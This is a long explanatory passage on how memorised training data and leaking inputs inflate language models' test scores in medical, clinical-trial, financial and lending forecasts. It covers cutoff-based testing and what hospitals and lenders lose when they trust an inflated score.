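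For the image test, the researchers compared the benchmark images with 1.85 million figures from medical papers. One version flagged 19.8% of SLAKE's images and 4.9% of VQA-RAD's, and a stricter version flagged 4.2% and 0.9%. The researchers looked at all 20 SLAKE images that either version had flagged. Nineteen showed the same type of scan from the same angle as the published figure, but of a different patient. The other might be a duplicate. Software can rate chest X-rays of two different people as nearly identical, so an automatic search for copied scans needs a human check, ideally by a radiologist.

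The models gained no clear advantage on questions about the flagged images. Compared with other questions, two models gave the correct answers slightly higher probabilities and two gave them slightly lower ones. This comparison cannot show whether Qwen2.5-VL gained from training on the SLAKE questions themselves, since that would probably have helped with flagged and unflagged images alike. The researchers did not measure that effect.

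### What models keep from medical training

The developers of some medical models disclose their training data. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, gave such models the start of a training document and counted how often the models reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the rest. They studied models that had continued pre-training on medical text and fine-tuned others on exam questions or on the records of 10,000 patients from Yale New Haven Health System. The table compares some of these models with ones that lacked the extra training.

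| Training text | Model | Tokens given | Without the training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III notes | Me-LLaMA 13B | 50 | 0.1% | 15.3% |
| Clinical guidelines | Meditron 7B | 50 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Yale records | Llama 3 8B | 50 | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Yale records | Llama 3 8B | 500 | 7.2% | 28.2% |

Me-LLaMA's developers trained it on notes from both MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, so a hospital should not use a MIMIC test to compare it with a model that has never seen those notes. The 15.3% probably overstates how much it remembers about individual patients, though. When the researchers read 400 of the passages that Meditron had reproduced from the guidelines, 192 were the same website disclaimer. Hospital notes have their own boilerplate, and the study had no control like the random reports in *EarlyDx*. (The comparison model for Me-LLaMA was also smaller, with 7 billion parameters.)

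The models kept much of this material after further training. The researchers fine-tuned Meditron on exam questions and checked what it could still recite. They report that up to 87% of the memorised content remained. To calculate this, they divided the number of passages the model could recite both before and after fine-tuning by the number it could recite at either time. Of the passages it could recite before fine-tuning, between 59% and 93% survived, depending on the source and prompt length. Bordt and colleagues found much faster forgetting, but they trained their models on billions of tokens of new text. The Meditron fine-tuning used far less text and changed only a small set of added parameters.

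Models fine-tuned on exam questions memorized fewer long passages, but they retained some traces of the questions. Given a MedQA training question with one answer option removed, the medical model Med-Llama-3 supplied the missing option word for word 15.0% of the time, compared with 6.5% for Llama 3. Fine-tuning also raised Meditron's accuracy on the MedQA test set, which it had not trained on in this experiment, from 27.0% to 47.1%.

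The Yale records gave a similar result. Llama 3's first diagnosis was correct for 48.6% of patients before fine-tuning and 54.8% after. Each patient contributed only one record, so none of the test patients were in the fine-tuning data, and memorised records cannot explain the gain. But the fine-tuned model reproduced 3,192 pieces of identifying information, mostly dates and ages, along with 901 names.

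Memorisation increased before the usual signs of overtraining appeared. With Med-Llama-3, it had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the Yale records, while accuracy on the test patients kept improving until the seventh. By the tenth pass, accuracy had fallen and the share of records from which the model recited a passage had grown from 7.5% to 11.6%. A hospital that stops training when accuracy on new patients peaks will therefore have a model that has already memorised some of its training records.

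Training on patient records does not always cause this much memorisation. Balachandran (2026), in *Osler*, trained two models to choose between given options, such as billing codes or levels of urgency. MIMIC-IV made up 35.4% of the training data. The smaller model's accuracy on MIMIC tasks with new patients rose from 62.4% to 76.0%, yet it reproduced none of 300 notes, which puts the true rate below about 1%. A membership test also did little better than chance. One likely reason is that training covered only about 15% of the available rows, whereas Med-Llama-3 was trained on every Yale record seven times. The model could also learn to choose the right option without learning much of the notes' wording.

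### When the same patient is in both sets

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records can easily test it on patients it has already seen. Suppose it picks 80% of its admissions at random for training and tests the model on the rest. If a test patient has been admitted twice, there is an 80% chance that the other admission was used for training. For a patient with k admissions, the chance that at least one of the others was is

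1 − 0.2^(k−1),

which is already 96% for three admissions.

MIMIC-IV has more than twice as many discharge summaries as patients, so at least 56% of the summaries must belong to patients who have more than one. With a random 80/20 split of the summaries, at least 44% of the test summaries would come from patients who also had a summary in the training set.

Those summaries are easier to get right because chronic illnesses come up at every admission and doctors often copy parts of old notes into new ones. A model could recognise an unusual history and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. Suppose it is right for 55% of new patients and 65% of patients it has trained on, and 45% of the test cases are patients it has trained on. It would then score 59.5%, which is 4.5 points above its accuracy on new patients. For comparison, fine-tuning Llama 3 on the Yale records improved its result by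 6.2 points in total.

Some of that extra accuracy would carry over to use in the hospital, since patients come back. But it would apply only to patients in the training data, and their share of all patients would shrink as new people arrived. A hospital can also put a returning patient's history in the prompt, which works for everyone whose records the hospital holds.

All three teams kept their training and test patients apart. Li, Qian and colleagues used one record per patient, Li, Guo and colleagues put all of a patient's visits in either the training set or the test set, and Balachandran also separated patients by date. None repeated the experiment with admissions split at random, so they did not measure how much patient overlap would have raised their scores. A hospital could measure this by scoring a model separately on new and returning patients, although returning patients may also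 be sicker and harder to diagnose.

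## Does testing on outcomes after the training cutoff solve the problem?

A model's training data can't include outcomes from after its developer stopped collecting data. If collection ended in December 2025, the training data may show who defaulted in 2019, but the model has to forecast who will default in March 2026. Some evaluators therefore test a model only on outcomes from after its training cutoff. Others compare its scores on cases from before and after the cutoff, and treat the difference as the amount by which contamination inflated the earlier scores. The second method is much weaker, because cases from the two periods usually differ in other ways.

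Both methods depend on knowing the cutoff, but *Fake Date Tests* (2026), a paper on economic forecasting, warns that stated cutoffs are vague and often wrong. It favors testing on periods after the model's release. If the model can search the web, limiting it to older pages is not a reliable safeguard. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that later information gets past date filters because the dates on web pages are unreliable.

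### Prices before and after the cutoff

Bordt and colleagues included an early example in their study of memorised tables. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the values of a share price, share index or exchange rate on 20 consecutive days and asked for the next day's value. The prompt named the series and the year. The models' training data ended in 2021. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true value. The baseline repeats the previous day's value.

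| Series | GPT-3.5, 2020 | GPT-3.5, 2022 | GPT-4, 2020 | GPT-4, 2022 | Baseline, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASDAQ | 0.65 | 1.35 | 0.07 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| MSCI World | 0.82 | 1.10 | 0.30 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| Netflix | 0.68 | 1.58 | 0.25 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Dollar to yuan | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Dollar to euro | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

In 2022, both models did worse than the baseline on all five series, and GPT-4's average error on the NASDAQ index was almost 19 times its 2020 error of 0.07%. Nobody can forecast a share index to within 0.07% on average, least of all in the year of the pandemic crash, so GPT-4 must have memorized many of the 2020 values. The study gives no baseline for 2020, so it can't show how much of the increase in error came from larger price movements in 2022, but those movements could hardly explain an increase that large.

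### Hindsight in financial forecasts

Finance researchers usually test a trading method by running it on past news, a test they call a backtest. They might use a language model to classify a 2020 headline as good or bad for the company's shares. If the model's training data included later reports of how the shares performed, the backtest exaggerates the model's skill. Economists call this look-ahead bias.

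Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name and a date, without any news, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". They measured the model's apparent recall as the probability of "up" plus the probability of "down". In July 2020, for example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose about 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". Across all companies, the measure was clearly above zero for the years before the model's December 2023 cutoff and fell almost to zero in the year after it.

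The researchers then had the model rate real headlines. When the rating was one step more favourable, the next day's return was 0.21 percentage points higher on average. This link was about a third stronger for each standard deviation increase in the recall measure, which suggests that memory contributed to the forecasts. But the model remembers heavily reported days best, and headlines may move prices more on those days anyway. The recall measure made no difference in 2024, as the researchers expected, but it was so close to zero that year that the test could hardly have found an effect.

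Models trained only on text from before a given date allow a more direct comparison. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DatedGPT*, trained twelve small models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024 and rated 61,290 headlines twice, once with the model from the year before each headline and once with the 2024 model. A rating one standard deviation higher went with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher for the earlier models and 0.330 points higher for the 2024 model. Hindsight therefore made the ratings look about a sixth more informative. The 0.264 points reported in the abstract is the return associated with the difference between the two models' ratings, not the amount by which hindsight inflated the result.

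Most of the apparent skill remained in this experiment, but each model has only 1.3 billion parameters. *Fake Date Tests* notes that models trained with date limits are several orders of magnitude smaller than current ones. Larger models usually memorise more, so hindsight may help them more.

Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, tested a method meant to suppress memorized information while existing models generate answers. In the model it affected most, the method cut average trading returns within the training period by 67.1%. In 2025, outside that period, returns for the three larger models changed little. This is what we would expect if the method mainly removes hindsight. But *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points out that part of the method's adjustment used inputs from after the cutoff, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work in real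 time.

Telling a model to ignore what it learned in training is easier but doesn't work. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) explains that a model can avoid mentioning later events while its forecasts still benefit from information about them.

Training on later data can also make forecasts worse. In *Does Training on Future Data Pay?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied small models that forecast share returns from past returns alone. The developers had trained a separate version on data up to the end of each year. For each forecast, the researchers compared the version whose data ended the year before with versions whose data also covered the forecast year or later. In 18 of 20 comparisons for the American market, the later versions had larger errors, possibly because patterns from later years fit the earlier market less well. Results were more mixed for models trained on companies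 worldwide. These models can't recall news stories, so the result is weak evidence about language models, but it does show that an evaluator can't assume that exposure to later data raised a score.

### Better scores just after the cutoff

A fall in scores after the cutoff doesn't prove contamination either. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, tested five leading models on questions about real events whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Four of the five models scored significantly better on the earlier half of their questions than on the later half, although none of the answers could have been in their training data. Models have the most information about the period just before their cutoff, and that information gradually goes out of date.

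Zhang and Stadie prove that an evaluator can't separate this effect from recall using scores alone, however many questions the test includes. They measure error with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). If a model's average Brier score on outcomes before the cutoff is 0.15, its score without recall could have been anything from 0.15 to 1. The evaluator needs outside information to narrow that range.

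They also show why a vague memory can matter. If recall moves a forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true outcome, the Brier score falls by a fraction

1 − (1 − w)² = w(2 − w).

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would give a borrower a 40% chance of default, and the borrower did default. The Brier score is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09. The model may then look much better calibrated than it is, even if it can't recite anything about this borrower.

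Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump at the cutoff, because ordinary knowledge should fade gradually, whereas memory of outcomes should stop at that date. On programming problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell by 9 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 9.5 at their own cutoffs, relative to other models, and neither fell significantly at the other dates tested. On the questions about events, none of four newer models showed a significant jump when compared with other companies' models. GPT-5.5 did show one when compared with forecasts that earlier OpenAI models had made in real time, but only 60 questions fell before the cutoff. The comparisons that found no significant jump could easily have missed a moderate effect.

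### Medical cases from after the cutoff

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is a medical test that adds new cases every week. The cases come from four online communities where verified physicians answer questions. Language models turn each discussion into a case description and break the physician's advice into a checklist of about six items. Another language model then marks the tested model's answer against the checklist, with penalties for errors. The first release had 2,756 cases. The researchers tested 38 models, and the best, GPT-5.2, scored 39.2%.

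The test's cases go back to January 2023, so many are older than the tested models' cutoffs, even though the title calls the test "contamination-free". The researchers therefore also scored each model on only the cases from after its cutoff, or after its release if the developer gave no cutoff. Of the 38 models, 32 (84%) did worse on these later cases than on the full set. The abstract presents this as confirmation of "pervasive data contamination risks", though the paper also attributes it to outdated medical knowledge.

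The 84% counts every fall, however small, and the largest was 3.99 points. The comparison understates the difference between old and new cases, because the full set contains both. If a share q of the cases is new, then

old score − new score = (full score − new score) / (1 − q).

With q = 0.5, a fall of 3.99 points would mean a difference of about 8 points between old and new cases. But the 32 falls are not independent evidence, because the models answered many of the same recent cases. A few unusually hard months would have lowered most of their scores together.

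The researchers tested six models on cases from January 2026, with and without access to medical reference texts, to find out whether outdated knowledge was the cause. The table shows the percentage scores for four of the models.

| Model | All cases | January 2026 | January 2026 with references |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 39.2 | 36.8 | 37.2 |
| Grok 4.1 | 28.3 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| GLM-4.5 | 22.5 | 16.2 | 20.5 |
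| Qwen3-14B | 15.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 |

The reference texts helped all six models, and Qwen3-14B recovered its whole loss. This suggests the models lacked some knowledge they needed. But the researchers didn't provide the texts for older cases, where the texts might have helped just as much. They also had no measure, such as physicians' scores on both sets of cases, of whether the newer cases were harder. In Microsoft's comparison of old and new case reports, described earlier, the AI systems generally did slightly better on the newest cases.

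### The wording of the questions

The gap between old and new questions also depends on who writes them. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested models on two kinds of question made from mathematics and physics papers published before and after the models' training cutoffs. A language model wrote the first kind, 1,643 problems that take several steps to solve. Accuracy on these averaged 2.2 points higher for papers published after the cutoff. The second kind used sentences from the papers' abstracts with important terms blanked out. On papers from an earlier benchmark, the share of blanks that three models filled in correctly was 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after the cutoff. On the researchers' own set of papers, it was 0.7 to 2.3 points lower.

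They found a similar effect with programming problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had done worse on problems from after their training cutoffs, but this pattern largely disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems without changing the solutions.

To see whether the models were drawing on the original papers, the researchers chose 40 papers known to be in OLMo 2's training data and estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. Models seem to rely much less on a text from their training data when the question doesn't repeat its wording.

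A score that holds steady after the cutoff doesn't show that the earlier material was absent from the training data. The model may have trained on it without gaining much, or the newer questions may have been easier. The researchers suspect that accuracy rose on newer papers partly because the number of simple papers grew.

LiveMedBench also uses language models to rewrite its source material, which should make the original discussions harder for a tested model to recall. This is another reason to doubt that contamination explains most of the fall in performance on new cases. Exam questions copied word for word from a revision site, by contrast, are much more like the fill-in-the-blank questions.

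### An audit of cancer-trial forecasts

Fezzi (2026) examined input leakage, recall and date-based testing together in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*. The task was to forecast whether a large late-stage cancer trial would finish or stop early. A model that could do this might help sponsors fix weak designs before they enrol patients. The main test contained 675 trials from the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov, all started after 2015. Sponsors or researchers had stopped 166 of them. In the wider dataset, lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only about 16% of stopped trials, and trouble recruiting patients was a more common reason, so the task measures completion rather than whether a drug works.

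Fezzi gave four language models each trial's design and asked for the probability that the trial would finish. For comparison, Fezzi also trained boosted trees on older trials. AUC here measures how well a model ranks completed trials above stopped ones. The two "ended" columns come from additional trials, discussed below.

| Model | Full record | Without enrolment | Registry number returned | Ended from December 2025 | Ended from July 2026 |
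|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 69% | 0.722 | 0.824 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 63% | 0.647 | 0.587 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 43% | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 46% | 0.574 | 0.634 |
| Boosted trees | 0.716 | 0.556 | – | 0.566 | 0.507 |
| Trials | 675 | 675 | 675 | 136 | 43 |

The scores on the full record are too high because one field reveals the outcome. Before a trial starts, the registry shows how many patients the sponsor plans to enrol, and once the trial ends, it shows how many actually enrolled. Completed trials had a median of 296 patients, compared with 96 for stopped trials, because a trial that stops early usually hasn't finished recruiting.

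The registry keeps every earlier version of a record, so Fezzi could compare planned and actual enrolment. Planned enrolment did not help predict which trials would finish (AUC 0.455). But dividing actual enrolment by planned enrolment gave an AUC of 0.755, better than boosted trees using every field. The trees depended almost entirely on this leak, and their AUC fell to 0.556 without the enrolment field. The language models' AUC fell by only 0.024 to 0.051 without it, so they had another source of information.

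That source was at least partly memory. Fezzi showed the models each trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asked whether they recognised it. They answered yes for 89% to 99% of the trials, which is weak evidence by itself. But they returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 43% to 69% of them. A model can't work out that number from a trial's design, so its training data must have included the trial.

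A model's ability to give a trial's number doesn't prove that it memorized the trial's outcome. When the models reported a definite outcome as a memory, they were right 72% to 87% of the time, but always answering "completed" would be right for 75% of the trials. The AUC of these reported outcomes, between 0.72 and 0.82, is better evidence that the models had memorized something about how the trials ended, although a model could have predicted an outcome from the trial's design and reported it as a memory.

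Claude's forecasts had an AUC of 0.919 on trials whose number it returned and 0.849 on the rest. DeepSeek's AUC was practically the same on both groups. Fezzi also gave the models only the number and title and invited them to use what they remembered. Every model's AUC was within 0.016 of its AUC when given the design without enrolment. Recall could explain this, but a title often names the drug and the disease, and Claude had an AUC of 0.870 when given only those. Some of that accuracy could come from general knowledge of which kinds of treatment tend to run into trouble.

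### A split by the wrong date

Researchers sometimes sort past cases by publication date to look for memorisation. Fezzi sorted the 675 trials by when their results appeared in the registry, to show how this can mislead.

| Results posted | Trials | Boosted trees, full record | Claude, full record | Claude, without enrolment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | 295 | 0.789 | 0.949 | 0.915 |
| 2023–24 | 243 | 0.735 | 0.908 | 0.887 |
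| From 2025 | 137 | 0.550 | 0.887 | 0.886 |

Claude's AUC fell only slightly on the newest results, while the AUC of boosted trees, which had no prior exposure to any of these trials, fell much further. At first sight, this seems to be evidence against memorisation by Claude. An evaluator might conclude that the newest trials were harder and that Claude still performed well on them.

But all 675 trials, including those with the newest results, had finished their main data collection before Claude's cutoff. Sponsors typically posted results about a year after that collection ended. Claude also returned the registry number for 66% of the trials in the newest group, about the same share as in the oldest. Because there was no unseen group for comparison, Claude's steady score can't show whether it relied on recall.

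The trees' decline came from the leaking field, enrolment. Among the oldest results, median enrolment was 63 patients in stopped trials and 311 in completed ones. Among the newest, the stopped trials had run for longer, and their median was 358, compared with 228.5 for completed trials. Low enrolment no longer indicated that a trial had been stopped, so the trees lost their main predictor. An ordinary model is a useful check on a test's difficulty only if its own inputs are free of such faults.

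### Trials that ended after the cutoff

Fezzi then collected 136 cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's training cutoff. None were in the original set. Fezzi gave the models the last version of each record before its status changed, with enrolment removed.

All four models did much worse. Claude's AUC fell from 0.899 to 0.722, with a 95% interval of 0.636 to 0.804, and GPT-5.5's fell from 0.844 to 0.647. Both were still better than chance, but Gemini and DeepSeek were not clearly better than chance. Claude beat boosted trees by 0.156, though the interval for that lead just includes zero.

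Inflation can't explain the whole fall, because the two sets of trials were selected differently. The original set included only trials with posted results, which the new set didn't require. The new trials were also all still listed as unfinished in late 2025, which excludes any already listed as stopped. Without enrolment data, the boosted trees scored about the same on both sets, but they had so little predictive skill to begin with that this is weak evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

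The date is also wrong for Claude, whose cutoff was June 2026. Of the 136 trials, 93 ended before July 2026, so their outcomes could have been in its training data. Claude's AUC was 0.679 on these trials and 0.824 on the 43 that ended later. If its AUC had fallen mainly because it could no longer recall outcomes, it should have done better on the 93 than on the 43. Either its training data contained little about the outcomes of the 93, or the new trials were harder to forecast for other reasons.

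The 43 trials are the only clean test of all the models with published cutoffs, and only nine of those trials stopped early. Each of the nine accounts for a ninth of the comparisons between stopped and completed trials, so ranking one of them badly can change the AUC by up to 0.11. The interval for Claude's AUC runs from 0.688 to 0.935. A registry may also update a trial's status long after the trial ends. Among the 136 trials, 27 had finished their main data collection before 2024, so news of some outcomes could have reached the training data before the registry was updated.

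### Comparing models with different cutoffs

Fezzi also compared models on the same trials, so that no model had a harder set than another. Claude could have seen outcomes from December 2025 to June 2026, but GPT-5.5 could not. If memory of outcomes gave Claude its lead, the lead should be larger on trials from that period than on later trials, whose outcomes neither model could have seen.

Instead, Claude's lead in AUC was smaller on the 93 trials that only Claude could have seen (0.010) than on the 43 that neither model could have seen (0.237). The difference is −0.227, with an interval of −0.447 to −0.042. Two comparisons with Gemini, whose published cutoff is March 2026, gave differences in the same direction, but their intervals include zero.

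This is evidence against the idea that remembered outcomes gave one model its lead over another on the recent trials. It is weaker evidence than three independent comparisons would provide, because all three use the same 43 later trials. If Claude did unusually well on those by luck, that would shift all three results in the same direction. Training data also tend to contain little about the months just before a cutoff, and Google warns that Gemini's knowledge of some subjects may end in January 2025.

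The comparison also doesn't rule out that memory mattered on the original 675 trials. Those trials had been around long enough to appear in papers and news reports for years, and Claude recognised more of them than the other models did. Its lead of 0.055 over GPT-5.5 on those trials could therefore be partly due to recall. A larger set of trials from after both cutoffs would show how well each model's skill extends to new cases.

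### Waiting for borrowers to default

A hospital can often confirm a diagnosis within days or weeks, so it can gather new test cases soon after a model's cutoff. A lender has to wait much longer. Suppose a bank tests a model with a June 2026 cutoff on three-year loans made from July 2026. It won't know the full outcome of even the first loans until July 2029. If it counts only defaults within the first year of each loan, it will still have to wait until mid-2028 for results on a full year's worth of loans. By then, the developer will probably have replaced the model.

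The model behind a product name can change within days. Fezzi ran the forecasts twice in October 2026, a few days apart. By the second run, Google was answering requests for the same Gemini model with a newer version, and the AUC on the full record rose from 0.815 to 0.868. A bank that tests one version for two years needs to be sure it can still use that version afterwards.

The bank could save time by testing the model on older loans that borrowers were still repaying at the cutoff. Someone who took out a loan in 2024 and was up to date in June 2026 might default that autumn, and that outcome couldn't have been in the model's training data. But this group leaves out everyone who defaulted in the first two years, much as Fezzi's newer set left out trials that had already stopped, so the test wouldn't show how well the model predicts defaults among new applicants. The bank would also have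 to give the model only the original application, because later records, such as the remaining balance, could reveal the outcome as enrolment did.

Even once the outcomes are known, there may be too few defaults for a precise result. If 8% of 1,000 borrowers default, a measured AUC of 0.70 has a margin of error of about 0.07. To reduce the margin to 0.02, the bank would need roughly 11,000 loans.

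The economy may also have changed between the two periods. If unemployment or interest rates rise, different borrowers struggle to repay, and a model can rank them less accurately even if it never relied on recall. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* makes the same point about trading tests from different periods. A bank can allow for this by scoring a logistic regression, fitted to earlier loans, on both periods. If the language model's AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.68 and the regression's falls from 0.73 to 0.71, changed conditions might account for 0.02 of the language model's fall and leave 0.04 unexplained.

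That calculation assumes the same conditions would affect both models equally. Zhang and Stadie show how much the choice of comparison model can matter. They found no significant inflation in the model they were auditing when they compared it with a well-matched model, but the estimated inflation rose to 0.055 on the Brier scale when they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model.

Dates matter even when loan records are private. Suppose a bank tests a 2026 model on restaurant loans from 2019 that have never left the bank's systems. The model's training data won't include these loans, but it will include reports that the pandemic closed restaurants the following year. The model may therefore rate the borrowers as risky for a reason that no loan officer could have known in 2019, and the test would overstate how well it can assess loans the bank makes today. Removing the dates would help only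 partly, because an interest rate or a mention of a government scheme can still reveal the period.

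## What goes wrong when a lender or hospital believes an inflated score?

Hospitals use a model's test scores to decide how many follow-up scans to book, and lenders use them to decide whom to refuse and how much interest to charge. If the scores are inflated because the model remembered test material from its training data, plans based on them will be wrong.

### Two invented examples

The numbers in these two examples are invented. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients, of whom 500 (5%) have a disease. On a public benchmark, a language model flagged 90% of ill patients and cleared 90% of healthy ones, but on the hospital's own patients both figures are 80%.

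| | Expected (90%) | Actual (80%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 450 | 400 |
| Ill patients missed | 50 | 100 |
| False alarms | 950 | 1,900 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill | 32% | 17% |

If one in five missed patients suffers lasting harm from late treatment, the hospital expects 10 such cases and gets 20. It also runs short of scans, because it booked 1,400 and the model flags 2,300 people. If it scans them in random order, about 157 of the 900 who have to wait are ill, which is more than the 100 ill patients the model misses.

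Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, of whom 800 would default, and refuses the 3,000 that the model rates as riskiest. The lender earns $400 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default. Based on the benchmark, the lender expects the refused group to contain 65% of the applicants who would default, but it contains only 50%.

| | Expected (65%) | Actual (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters refused | 520 | 400 |
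| Defaulters approved | 280 | 400 |
| Default rate on 7,000 approved loans | 4.0% | 5.7% |
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 2,480 | 2,600 |
| Profit | $1,008,000 | $240,000 |

The lender loses about three quarters of its expected profit, and 120 more people who would have repaid can't get a loan. The model is still useful to the lender, since refusing 3,000 applicants at random would have lost it $784,000. Whether the lender should use the model depends on how well the alternatives work.

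### Choosing the worse model

Suppose the hospital already uses a logistic regression that is right for 85% of ill patients and 85% of healthy ones. It misses 75 patients and raises 1,425 false alarms. Based on the benchmark score, the hospital would expect switching to the language model to prevent 25 missed cases and 475 false alarms, but switching would add that many of each instead.

Inflation leads to the wrong choice of model only if it is larger than the language model's real disadvantage. Here the inflation is 10 points and the disadvantage is 5. If the language model were actually better, the hospital would choose correctly but still book too few scans. Inflation of this size is realistic, given that GPT-4's 17-point lead over logistic regression on the Titanic table shrank to one point when researchers disguised the data.

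On loan data, language models have mostly performed worse than conventional methods, so a lender that runs the comparison is less likely to be misled by an inflated score. It could still choose badly by relying on the wrong measure. In Datta and Prahallad's study of credit-card defaults, the language model had the best F1 score of any single model (0.50), but the random forest was better at ranking customers by risk. F1 depends on the cutoff each model uses to predict default, and a lender can change that cutoff.

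### Setting cutoffs from false confidence

A doctor has to decide how high a patient's risk must be before a scan or treatment is worthwhile. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, use a standard rule:

cutoff = harm / (harm + benefit),

where the harm is to a healthy person who gets unnecessary treatment and the benefit is to an ill person who gets treated. If the benefit is four times the harm, the cutoff is 20%.

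With that cutoff, four false alarms cancel out one correctly flagged patient. The hospital in the example expected a net benefit equivalent to 450 − 950/4 = 212.5 correctly flagged patients. It gets 400 − 1,900/4 = −75, which is worse than following up nobody. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) splits net benefit per patient into two parts, which gives

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × [(p − t) + (y − p)].

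Here s is the share of patients flagged, t is the cutoff, p is the average predicted risk among flagged patients, and y is the share of them who turn out to be ill. The hospital believes p is 32%, 12 points above the cutoff. But only 17% of the flagged patients are ill, so the calibration error of −15 points more than cancels the expected gain.

Language models can be badly calibrated even without contamination. *DIASENTINEL* (2026) describes a diabetes screening system whose language model gave an average one-year risk of about 21%, but only about 6% of the patients developed the disease. The developers corrected this by rescaling the probabilities. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on census data. The models trained to follow instructions ranked people well but gave overconfident probabilities when they answered multiple-choice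 questions. Asking them to state a probability as a number improved calibration considerably. Most studies of clinical language models concentrate on ranking, as *CURA* (2026) points out, so a hospital may have no calibration results to look at.

A model that answers only "high" or "low" applies a cutoff that nobody chose. Liu, Ding and colleagues tested four open models on the Pima diabetes table. Llama 3.1 70B answered "high" for 93% of the women who developed diabetes and 53% of those who did not. At those rates, the hospital in the example would get 5,035 false alarms. The researchers also told the models how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. Only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording shifted in the right direction both when the stated harm of a missed case changed and when that of a false alarm did. The models had probably seen this table, but remembering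 it can't have helped much, since a model that remembered the outcomes would not have flagged half of the women who stayed well.

### Memory and stated confidence

Busch, Tacke and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?*, compared models' stated confidence on memorised and unfamiliar data. They gave seven recent language models 30 to 1,000 molecules, each with a measured property. Each model then predicted that property for another molecule and gave a standard deviation for its uncertainty.

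The researchers used 150 test molecules from each of four datasets. For three of the datasets, they found none of the test molecules in seven open collections of training text, and no model showed significant recall of the published values. On the fourth, ESOL, which lists how well molecules dissolve in water, six of the seven models failed the memory check, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 reproduced 37% of the published values to three significant figures.

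On the three clean datasets, the rank correlation between stated uncertainty and actual error was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4. On ESOL it was about 0.4 to 0.6, so the models' stated uncertainty seemed to be a better guide to their errors. Busch and colleagues conclude that an uncertainty test on memorised data partly measures how confidently a model recalls values. Recall probably doesn't fully explain the higher correlations, because TabPFN, a tabular model trained only on artificial data, also did better on ESOL.

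A breakdown of Sonnet's results gives clearer evidence. The researchers compared 63 ESOL molecules whose value at least one model had recited with 50 that no model had. When stated uncertainties are the right size, the ratio of the typical error to the stated uncertainty is about 1.0. Sonnet's ratio was 0.42 on the recited molecules and 1.27 on the others. Pooling the two groups gives about 0.90, so a tester who looked only at the whole set would think the uncertainties were about right, even though they were too small for the molecules Sonnet had to predict.

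The molecules that the models did not recite were also harder in general, but this explains only part of the difference. TabPFN's error was 1.3 times as large on them as on the recited ones, while the error of the four language models that recited the most was 1.9 to 2.4 times as large. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on patients or borrowers, but a hospital that uses old exam questions to judge a model's confidence could make the same mistake.

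### Deciding when to ask a person

A hospital might let a model handle the cases it is confident about and send the rest to a doctor. Suppose that on a public test the model is confident about 8,000 of 10,000 cases and gets 2% of those wrong, or 160 cases. If it stays just as confident on 10,000 new patients but gets 8% wrong, 640 errors reach patients without a doctor seeing them. If its confidence drops along with its accuracy, it may be confident about only 5,000 cases, leaving doctors 5,000 to review instead of 2,000. The ESOL results suggest a mixture of the two, since the models' stated uncertainties were larger for unrecited molecules but didn't grow as much as their errors.

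Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and call a doctor if the answers differ. This too can look better on memorised data, because a model tends to give the same answer each time it recalls a value. Busch and colleagues asked for each prediction three times. Disagreement between the answers predicted the error better than the stated uncertainty did in 24 of 42 combinations of model and number of examples on ESOL, but in only 8 of 126 on the clean datasets.

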